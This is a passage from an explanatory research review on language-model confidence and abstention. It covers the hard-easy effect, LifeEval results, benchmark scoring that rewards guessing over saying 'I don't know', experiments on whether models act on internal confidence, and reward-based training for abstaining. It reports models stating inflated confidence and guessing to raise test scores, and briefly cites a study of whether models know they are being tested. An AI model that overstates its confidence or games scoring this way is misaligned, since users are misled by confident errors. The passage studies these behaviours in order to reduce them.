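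Juslin and colleagues suspect that much of the effect comes from the way researchers calculate it. On a two-option question, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so people who are right half the time can only be overconfident, and people who are always right can only be underconfident. Luck also contributes, because overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of right answers. If everyone has a 75% chance of being right and says so, those who happen to score 80% look underconfident and those who score 70% look overconfident.

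In 17 samples from the researchers' own laboratory, overconfidence was 0.63 points lower for each additional percentage point of accuracy, so average confidence was only 0.37 points higher. Correcting for the ends of the scale and for luck reduced the difference in overconfidence to 0.20 points, with a margin of error of 0.27, so the corrected data are consistent with no effect.

The choice of questions also affects measured overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 130 samples and found that average confidence was 73% both on questions that researchers had selected and on questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all pairs of large German cities. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. The researchers had apparently favoured trick questions, which lower accuracy without lowering confidence. A benchmark built from questions that earlier language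 models failed could make later models look overconfident for the same reason.

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out when the hard-easy effect must appear. Across a series of tests, overconfidence falls as accuracy rises whenever average confidence rises by less than one point for each point of accuracy. Almost everyone meets this condition, even a person whose confidence in each answer is exactly right, because luck changes the score on a short test but not the person's confidence. Merkle concludes that finding the effect is not evidence for one explanation over another. This also applies to accounts such as Ferrell's, in which people fail to adjust the boundaries between their confidence levels when questions get harder.

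### Language models on questions of known difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 and published their analysis plan in advance. They classed five as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six as chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). The six sets of questions covered general knowledge, science, logic, reading and life expectancy. In five sets, the models answered each question and gave a probability that their answer was right. In the sixth, they rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of which were false.

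Across all the sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the gap varied widely. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 86% and its accuracy was 36%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, o3's stated confidence was 76% and its accuracy was 98%. These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

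The researchers designed LifeEval for that purpose. A typical question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the age, the sex, or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the probability that each guess falls within the margin, so the researchers don't have to estimate it from a limited number of right and wrong answers. This removes the effect of luck that affected the studies of people. The confidence scale also runs from 0 to 1, without a floor at 50%.

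At the hardest level, a margin of 1 year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. At the easiest, a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. A straight line through these two points is approximately s = 0.29 + 0.56p and crosses perfect calibration at about 0.66. Its slope is close to that of the illustrative line, but its crossing point is much lower. Two points aren't enough to show that the relation is linear, and averaging hides large differences between models.

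| LifeEval results | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average actual probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Increase in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Difficulty here means 1 minus the probability of success for the best possible guess. An increase of 0 would mean that confidence falls as fast as ability, and an increase of 1 would mean that it doesn't fall at all. Since most of the models guessed nearly as well as possible, their confidence slopes were roughly 0.83 for the reasoning models and 0.27 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had an increase of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with the margin.

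Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the written reasoning for specific values from the tables, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the responses with no such evidence, the average increases were 0.197 and 0.728, almost the same as before. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each produced fewer than 50 of these responses, so their separate figures are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence, because 692 of its 751 responses showed no sign of memorisation, and its increase was 0.177.

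It is harder to tell whether reasoning itself improves calibration, because the two groups also differ in age, size and training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model, had an increase of only 0.192. Across its question sets, the study also discarded 54 responses in which a model wrote "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because the plan had no rule for scoring them. These were too few to change the averages much, but they were among the clearest expressions of doubt in the data.

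### Telling flattening from a rewarded overstatement

Training could also raise stated confidence directly, if the people or programs that score answers give higher scores to ones that sound sure. In the simplest version, this adds a fixed amount to stated confidence at every level of difficulty, which would produce overconfidence on hard questions but not the underconfidence that LifeEval found on easy ones. Such a reward could still have contributed to the chat models' average overconfidence of about 14 points, though it would not explain why their confidence was unresponsive to difficulty.

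Changing the incentive while keeping the questions the same would be more informative. If flattening is the whole explanation, announcing a penalty for overstated confidence should leave stated confidence unchanged. Such an experiment needs a careful control, because almost any added text can affect stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that criticism, praise and irrelevant remarks placed before their questions all raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probabilities.

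A researcher can also compare held and stated confidence on the same questions. If both fall too slowly as questions get harder, the error is in the model's estimate of its own ability. If held confidence falls in step with p but stated confidence does not, the stated figure leaves out information the model has. A reward could cause this, but so could rounding or random error. Evidence from the model's decisions, such as whether to answer a question, would help to show which figure it acts on.

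Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning is a more direct way to examine the effect of the reward. Zhang and colleagues sorted answers into bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The average gap was 0.19 for base models and 0.29 for instruction-tuned ones, as expected if tuning rewards overstatement. But the larger tuned models also had token probabilities closer to 1, so the confidence they held, as well as the confidence they stated, may have risen.

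Jiang and colleagues found direct evidence that a reward can do this. They trained 50 copies of a model to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from short lists. The favoured word had the highest reading on their confidence direction in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36% afterwards. When 20 of the trained models had to use their favoured word in the names in a computer program, they also wrote fewer explanatory comments. Raising the activations directly had the same effect. A reward of this kind changes held confidence itself, so even a faithful report of it can be too high.

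## When answering beats abstaining

Even a model with a perfect estimate of its chance of being correct needs a rule for how high that chance must be before it answers. The best rule depends on how heavily the test scoring or training reward penalizes errors.

### The answer threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns 0. With success probability p, the expected score of answering is

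p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

This is above 0 when p(1 + L) > L, so answering beats abstaining when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The last four columns below give the expected score of answering.

| Error penalty L | Answer threshold t | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
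| 9 | 0.90 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A question with a success probability of 0.8 is worth answering when an error costs 3 points but not when it costs 9.

Giving partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive without negative marks. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should answer only when p is above 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the scoring for L = 3. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their experiments because they find it easier to understand.

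No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. For example, an invented weight limit for a lift usually does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking holds for any penalty L above 0, so it doesn't set the threshold for answering.

A model can apply the threshold only to its own estimate of p. Suppose its confidence is 0.35 + 0.6p, the flattened line from the previous chapter. At L = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the model answers whenever p exceeds 0.25. It therefore attempts questions with p = 0.3 and loses an average of 0.4 points on each, even though it applies the threshold correctly to its own estimate.

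### How tests score an abstention

Most tests set L to 0, which makes the threshold 0. Because p cannot be negative, a guess never has a lower expected score than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version for any grader that gives each response 1 or 0 and every abstention 0. There are finitely many possible answers and at least one earns the point, so a test-taker must think that at least one has some chance of being right. That answer has a positive expected score. A search tool may raise p, but when the search finds nothing, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining.

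To find out how common this grading is, they selected ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions from dozens of academic fields).

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. An invented answer may therefore outscore an honest "I don't know" even on WildBench. The survey covers only headline tests. One of the leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection, which includes some questions whose correct answer is "I don't know".

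Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but this does little to discourage guessing, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

### From scoring to confident errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that this way of scoring keeps confident errors common. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Most influential tests score a guess higher than an abstention.
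2. Developers select models and training methods partly by their scores on these tests.
3. Models have a usable estimate of their own chances, so they could abstain when it is low.
4. Behaviour that scores well on tests carries over to ordinary use.

If all four are true, different scoring would have led the same models to withhold some of the confident errors that users see. Without a usable estimate, a model could only answer everything or abstain from everything, whatever the scoring.

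The first premise rests on arithmetic and a survey, so it is hard to deny outright, but how much it matters is open to doubt. The gain from a guess is p, which is tiny for a randomly guessed birthday, and developers seem unlikely to notice it. However, most guesses are better than random, and a benchmark contains thousands of questions.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much guessing can matter. Kalai and colleagues tested o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice, first with the questions alone and then with a statement that errors carried no penalty and the model should make its best guess. The results from the questions alone differ somewhat from OpenAI's earlier figures but show the same pattern.

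| SimpleQA results | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, with instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, with instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Given only the questions, o4-mini leads GPT-5-mini by 4.6 points in accuracy. When both models are instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini leads by 1.6 points, so the first ranking reflected willingness to guess and not knowledge. The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, but that was enough to reverse the ranking. If a right answer earns one point, a penalty of just over 0.1 points per error would have cancelled the gain.

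Some tests penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues mention a "net score", which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a recent source for it. But they argue that specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards, where a good result on one of them is weighed against lower scores on many accuracy tests.

### How accuracy rankings discourage abstention

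The second premise is about developers' choices, which outsiders mostly can't observe. Google and OpenAI have published results on many of the surveyed benchmarks, but this shows only that the companies pay attention to those benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA, so accuracy on one test is not the only thing that determines whether a model is released. For the premise to hold, it is enough that a change that reduces errors is harder to adopt if it also reduces accuracy.

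Kalai and colleagues tested whether a simple fix would run into this problem. In February 2026, they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. This check uses agreement between samples as a measure of held confidence, with only two samples, the fewest possible.

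The table gives results for the questions alone, without and with the check. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the score at L = 1, calculated from the published scores and accurate to about a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
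| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who ranked systems by accuracy would reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reduced right answers by 10 percentage points and wrong answers by 19, which improves the overall score if the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a right answer. For the other three models, an even smaller penalty would justify the check.

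The researchers then repeated the experiment with the scoring rule written into each question, which they call an open rubric. The rule gave credit for abstaining equivalent to an error penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. Error penalties are an old idea (Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper on pattern recognition by C. K. Chow), but tests have usually applied them after the test-taker has answered, when it is too late to adjust. If the rule is hidden, a model that often abstains scores best under some penalties and one that rarely abstains scores best under others. Stating the rule makes it possible for one model to score best under every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. OpenAI calls this behavioural calibration, and researchers can test for it without asking the model for a confidence figure.

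Stating a penalty of L = 1 raised every model's score even without the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, in all cases but one. Adding the check raised scores further at every penalty, by 0.03 to 0.12 points at L = 1.

With a stated penalty of 0, the check also raised accuracy, by 0.01 to 0.02, but this part of the comparison is less fair than it looks. Because abstaining is pointless at L = 0, the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. A developer could do the same on an ordinary accuracy test and raise accuracy there too. The open rubric instead gives developers a reason to build one system that guesses when errors carry no penalty and abstains when they do.

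At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, although the questions stated the scoring rule. A system that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The scoring no longer rewarded these guesses, so it can't be the immediate reason for them. Either the models overestimated their chances of being right, as expected from the flattened confidence curve, or they did not fully act on their estimates.

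The experiment shows that accuracy scores would penalize one particular fix. It involved no training, so it does not show that such scores produced the models' habits.

### Whether models act on their confidence

A model might contain a good estimate of its chances of answering correctly and still not use it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in four stages in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They rewrote SimpleQA questions as four-option multiple choice and used 1,000 of them for the main experiments. Most of their detailed results are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

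In the first stage, GPT-4o had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence by the token probability of the option it chose, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 90% of the time.

The second stage added a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o got 30.0% of the questions right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its right answers fell by 33.7 percentage points from the first stage and its wrong answers by 22.9. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the change raises the score only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points.

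GPT-4o was more likely to abstain from a question in the second stage if its confidence had been lower in the first. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%, which would be the right threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 3.3. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text.

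But GPT-4o shifted only gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose. According to the fitted curve, it still abstained about a quarter of the time at 97% confidence, and confidence explained less than half of the variation in its choices. This is probably why its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

The third stage tested for a causal effect in the open model Gemma 3 27B. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the model's activations over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, and subtracted the average over 25 on which that preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the resulting direction should not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added or subtracted this direction while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

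| Gemma 3 27B | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push toward low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push toward high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without any push. The researchers attribute 67% of the push's effect to probability shifting from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

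This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The researchers built it from the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so it may partly encode a tendency to abstain for any reason. They also attribute most of the effect to a shift in probability, which is very close to the outcome because a model normally picks its most probable option.

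In the fourth stage, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold. A stated penalty may therefore fail because of its wording, even in a model that can follow it.

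GPT-4o abstained too often, whereas the four models that scored below zero on the open-ended questions answered too often. The two experiments used different models, question formats and instructions, and GPT-4o saw an explicit abstention option next to the answers. The same model can answer too often in one setting and too rarely in another.

In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for token probabilities, which better predicted whether an answer was right. Gemma's activations just before its answer contained information about both measures. But they distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, at 59% in the same kind of paired comparison, and contained no further information about correctness that helped predict abstention. So the models do act on an estimate of their chances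 of being right, but Gemma's estimate was poor. Better scoring can make a model use its estimate more carefully without improving the estimate.

### The internal choice between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions were about things nobody knows, and others came with a passage that lacked the fact needed to answer them.

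Just before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every possible token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that don't begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and subtracted the highest score among tokens that do. This difference, which they call the commit-abstain margin, is positive when the model leans toward answering. Its sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

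In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was lower for the unanswerable one 81% of the time on average. But it was still above zero for more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions, and the models answered them. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the network contained information that could have prevented the answer.

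To find the source of the margin, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the gates to open and, separately, to close. A component counted as part of the circuit if its gate resisted either push, as about 5% did in a typical model. Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention, whose contribution was often too small to reverse the lead that answering had already built up.

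Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the output of these components. Moderately amplifying the abstention components reduced the answer rate on unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the abstention rate on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. This amounts to raising the threshold for answering.

A small separate network was better at deciding whether to answer, using the contribution of each component before the model added them together. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the models' own margin, and wrongful abstentions fell to 12.7%. The models therefore contained the information for a better decision, which supports the third premise more strongly than Gemma's weak estimates do.

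The study has two limits as evidence about scoring. First, it does not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, which SimpleQA measures, and a model may recognise an unanswerable question more easily than a gap in its own knowledge. Second, it does not test what causes the balance between the components. A reward for guessing should tilt that balance toward answering, but before any intervention the models wrongly abstained slightly more often than they wrongly answered.

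### From tests to ordinary use

Kalai and colleagues describe current language models as permanently in exam mode. People guess in exams but still tell a friend when they don't know something, and a model that learned the same distinction could guess on tests without harming users. Students, however, know when they are sitting an exam, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A model has little basis for telling a test from ordinary use, because a SimpleQA question looks like something a user might type and doesn't mention scoring.

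GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the plain questions, but on under 2% when an instruction to guess was added. Its developer had evidently made it cautious by default despite the pressure of accuracy tests, so the habit seen in o4-mini is not an inevitable product of modern training.

Open rubrics create a similar problem for the proposed remedy, because a model could abstain correctly when a question states a penalty and go back to guessing when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely specify a confidence threshold in real requests, so tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. These tests need a penalty that suits the situation, which the model would have to infer from context.

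To test the fourth premise directly, researchers could train copies of one model under different scoring rules and then compare their errors in ordinary conversations. Experiments that reward abstention during training include the first step but not the second.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on about 8,000 questions. One of their datasets, MedMCQA, contains four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and they added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The models earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. The researchers varied the reward for abstaining, r, between training runs.

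Answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. It beats abstaining when this exceeds r, which happens when p is above the threshold t = (1 + r)/2. The last two columns give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Reward r | Threshold t | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
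| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

Abstention changed in the direction the threshold model predicts. At r = −0.5, the threshold equals the 25% chance of guessing correctly among four options, so abstaining is never worthwhile, and neither model abstained. Both abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. Since each column starts from the same model and questions, this is direct evidence that scoring during training changes how often a model answers.

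The two models responded very differently to the same rewards. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer. If it could not tell its better answers from its worse ones, it would have had to treat each answer as having a 47% chance of being right, and the best policy would have changed from always answering to always abstaining once r passed about −0.06. Its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% between r = −0.25 and r = 0, and reached 100% at r = 0.3. It had some ability to judge its answers, because 15 of the 21 points it still attempted at r = 0 were right.

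Qwen originally got 67.5% of the questions right, so if it couldn't judge its answers, it should have kept answering everything until r reached 0.35. Instead, at r = 0.3, it abstained on 41% of the questions and got 82% of its answers right. Its average reward was about 0.50, compared with 0.35 for the original model's answers and 0.30 for constant abstention. Right answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0% of all questions, but wrong answers also fell, from 32.5% to 10.3%.

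These figures are rough because the test sets had only about 100 questions, which gives a share near 50% a margin of error of about 10 points. At r = 0, Qwen abstained on 16% of the questions, but its answers were no more accurate than the original model's. This may be chance, or the abstentions may have been poorly chosen.

On open-ended mathematics problems, rewarding abstention failed for a different reason. Before training, Granite wrote "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the problems, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. After training with r = −0.25, Granite never abstained, although its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%.

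Jha and colleagues therefore taught the model to abstain first, by training it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After this step and reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, Granite got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They note that this halves the original model's errors and lowers its accuracy by about 10 points. Compared with the version that had reinforcement learning alone, however, its error rate was 8 points lower and its accuracy 31 points lower. It was also right on a smaller share of the problems it attempted, 57% instead of 66%, because random examples don't teach a model which problems to abstain on.

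A more targeted method, which added "I don't know" to the training data only for questions the original model had got wrong, did worse on these problems. With the same reward, the model answered 21% of them correctly and 34% incorrectly, and abstained on 44%. Jha and colleagues suspect that the model could not recover because abstentions made up too much of the training data, about 60%.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence figure

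A reward for abstaining teaches a model one confidence threshold for answering, which may be wrong for the next user. The alternative is to have the model state its probability of being right and to reward it with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score, for example, subtracts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.21 points on average by stating 30% and 0.57 by stating 90%.

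Training can give the usual point for a right answer and subtract a penalty equal to the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A model that states its true chance p of being right then has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p and never falls below zero, the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence accurately. For a guess with p = 0.3, the expected reward is 0.09 if the model states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%. A reward for accuracy alone would average 0.3 in both cases.

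Pretraining tends to keep miscalibration small because it uses a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each next word.

A model trained on the combined reward has no incentive to abstain, since even a guess with 5% confidence earns slightly more than nothing. The user then has to apply the threshold by ignoring answers whose stated confidence is too low for the purpose. Kalai and colleagues think it may be better in many applications to withhold such answers, particularly from people who disregard low-confidence warnings.

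## How confident errors change as questions get harder

Greater difficulty makes any answer more likely to be wrong, but it can also lead the model to abstain. Whether confident errors become more or less common depends on which effect is stronger. If abstaining is the only way the model expresses doubt, then

share of questions answered wrongly = share answered × (1 − p).

The logistic curve supplies p, while the model's confidence and the answer threshold determine the share answered.

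### Three shapes

The table below applies this formula to the curve's five success probabilities. It is a worked example, not experimental results. The model answers only when its confidence is above the threshold, so it abstains when the two are equal. An error penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, and "flattened" confidence follows the line 0.35 + 0.6p.

| Difficulty minus ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
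|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability p | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, no penalty | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Wrong, L = 1, perfect calibration | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, L = 1, flattened confidence | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Wrong, L = 1, flattened confidence that varies | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

With no penalty, the model answers every question, so errors keep rising as questions get harder. Confidence has no effect on this row, so a perfectly calibrated model makes the same errors as a badly calibrated one. The calibrated model answers even the hardest questions, where its held confidence is only 0.12.

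With a penalty and perfect calibration, the error rate rises as questions get harder until p reaches 0.5, after which there are no errors. All the errors are therefore on easy and moderately difficult questions. The error rate is highest just on the easy side of the threshold, where almost half of the answers are wrong.

Flattened confidence moves the stopping point to p = 0.25, so errors rise to almost three quarters of questions before they disappear. The extra errors come from overconfidence and can occur without misreporting. This row differs from the no-penalty row only on the hardest questions, so the penalty would appear to have no effect on a test without them.

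### From a step to a hump

The sudden drop to zero occurs because every question at a given difficulty has the same confidence. Real models shift gradually from answering to abstaining, as GPT-4o did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. Suppose instead that confidence is spread evenly within 0.15 of the flattened line, capped at 1, and that this variation is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The share of questions with confidence above 0.5 is then 2p when p is below 0.5, and the model answers every question when p is higher.

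At p = 0.27, the model answers 54% of questions and gets 73% of those wrong, which is 39% of all questions. At p = 0.12, it answers 24% and gets 88% of those wrong, or 21% of all questions. The step has become a hump that peaks at p = 0.5. With the same spread around perfectly calibrated confidence, the hump is lower and peaks on easier questions, at p = 0.65, where the model answers 35% of questions wrongly. If the model tended to be more confident when it was right, it would abstain on more of the questions it would get wrong, and the hump would be lower still.

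The hump is in the number of errors per question asked. Among the questions the model answers, the share it gets wrong still rises from 12% to 88% as questions get harder. Users therefore have more reason to distrust an answer to one of the hardest questions, even though the model makes fewer such errors in total.

Moving the threshold should change the number of confident errors even if the questions stay the same. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, found some support for this in a small study of one open model, GPT-OSS-20B. Praising caution in the prompt reduced confident errors and increased hedging, while praising competence produced shorter and riskier answers. The cautious wording also modestly improved accuracy when the model reasoned at length, so a shift in threshold doesn't fully explain the change.

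### When a wrong answer passes as right

So far, every wrong answer has cost L points. But a grader or user may take a wrong answer to be right, and difficulty could make this more likely. With an acceptance rate of f, a wrong answer earns 1 point with probability f and loses L points with probability 1 − f, so its average cost is

k = L(1 − f) − f.

The expected score of answering is p − k(1 − p). This is the formula for the basic threshold with k in place of L, so answering beats abstaining when

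p > k/(1 + k).

If k is zero or negative, any answer with a chance of being right beats abstaining.

| Error penalty L | f = 0 | f = 0.25 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being marked right, p + (1 − p)f, exceeds L/(1 + L). At L = 3, this threshold is 75%. If the grader accepts half of all wrong answers, a model that is right half the time exactly reaches the threshold. If the grader accepts three quarters of them, even a guess with no chance of being correct reaches it.

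A higher penalty can make up for a lenient grader, but the penalty needed rises quickly as f increases. To keep the threshold at 0.75, the penalty must be 3 when f = 0, 7 when f = 0.5, and 15 when f = 0.75.

Now suppose that f rises with difficulty. Confident errors keep rising as long as p stays above a falling threshold. The next illustration uses L = 3 and perfect calibration to compare two ways f might rise.

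| Difficulty minus ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability p | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Answering pays if f is above | any value | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| f, early rise | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Share answered wrongly | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| f, late rise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Share answered wrongly | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

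If f rises early, errors increase with each step up in difficulty, despite the penalty and the model's perfect calibration. If f rises late, errors vanish at medium difficulty and return on the hardest questions, where the grader catches only one in five errors. If f is constant, errors can't return after vanishing. Changing its value only changes how hard questions must be before the model stops answering, unless f is high enough to make every guess worthwhile.

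Graders also reject right answers. If g is the share of right answers they reject, and t is the basic threshold L/(1 + L), answering pays when

p > (t − f)/(1 − f − g),

provided that the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. With L = 3 and f = 0.5, rejecting a fifth of right answers raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.83. As Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader errors, the quantity 1 − f − g also determines how strongly a reward separates right answers from wrong ones. If the errors are random and it is zero, training gets no information about correctness.

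### Whether checking gets harder with difficulty

A grader with a reliable answer key has little trouble with hard questions, because it only has to compare two answers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 used an answer key to grade answers to Korean university entrance exam problems. Simple rules could also grade 70,431 of the answers, and GPT-5 was too lenient on 0.50% of these and too strict on 0.19%. The share of wrong answers that GPT-5 accepted must be somewhat higher than 0.50%, since that figure is a percentage of all 70,431 answers, but it is small unless very few of the answers were wrong.

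A grader with an answer key can still reject right answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that exact text matching rejected 48 of 115 right answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Looser matching rejected 19 right answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. Under exact matching at L = 3, no answer would be worth giving, however sure the model was, because only 58% of right answers earned a point.

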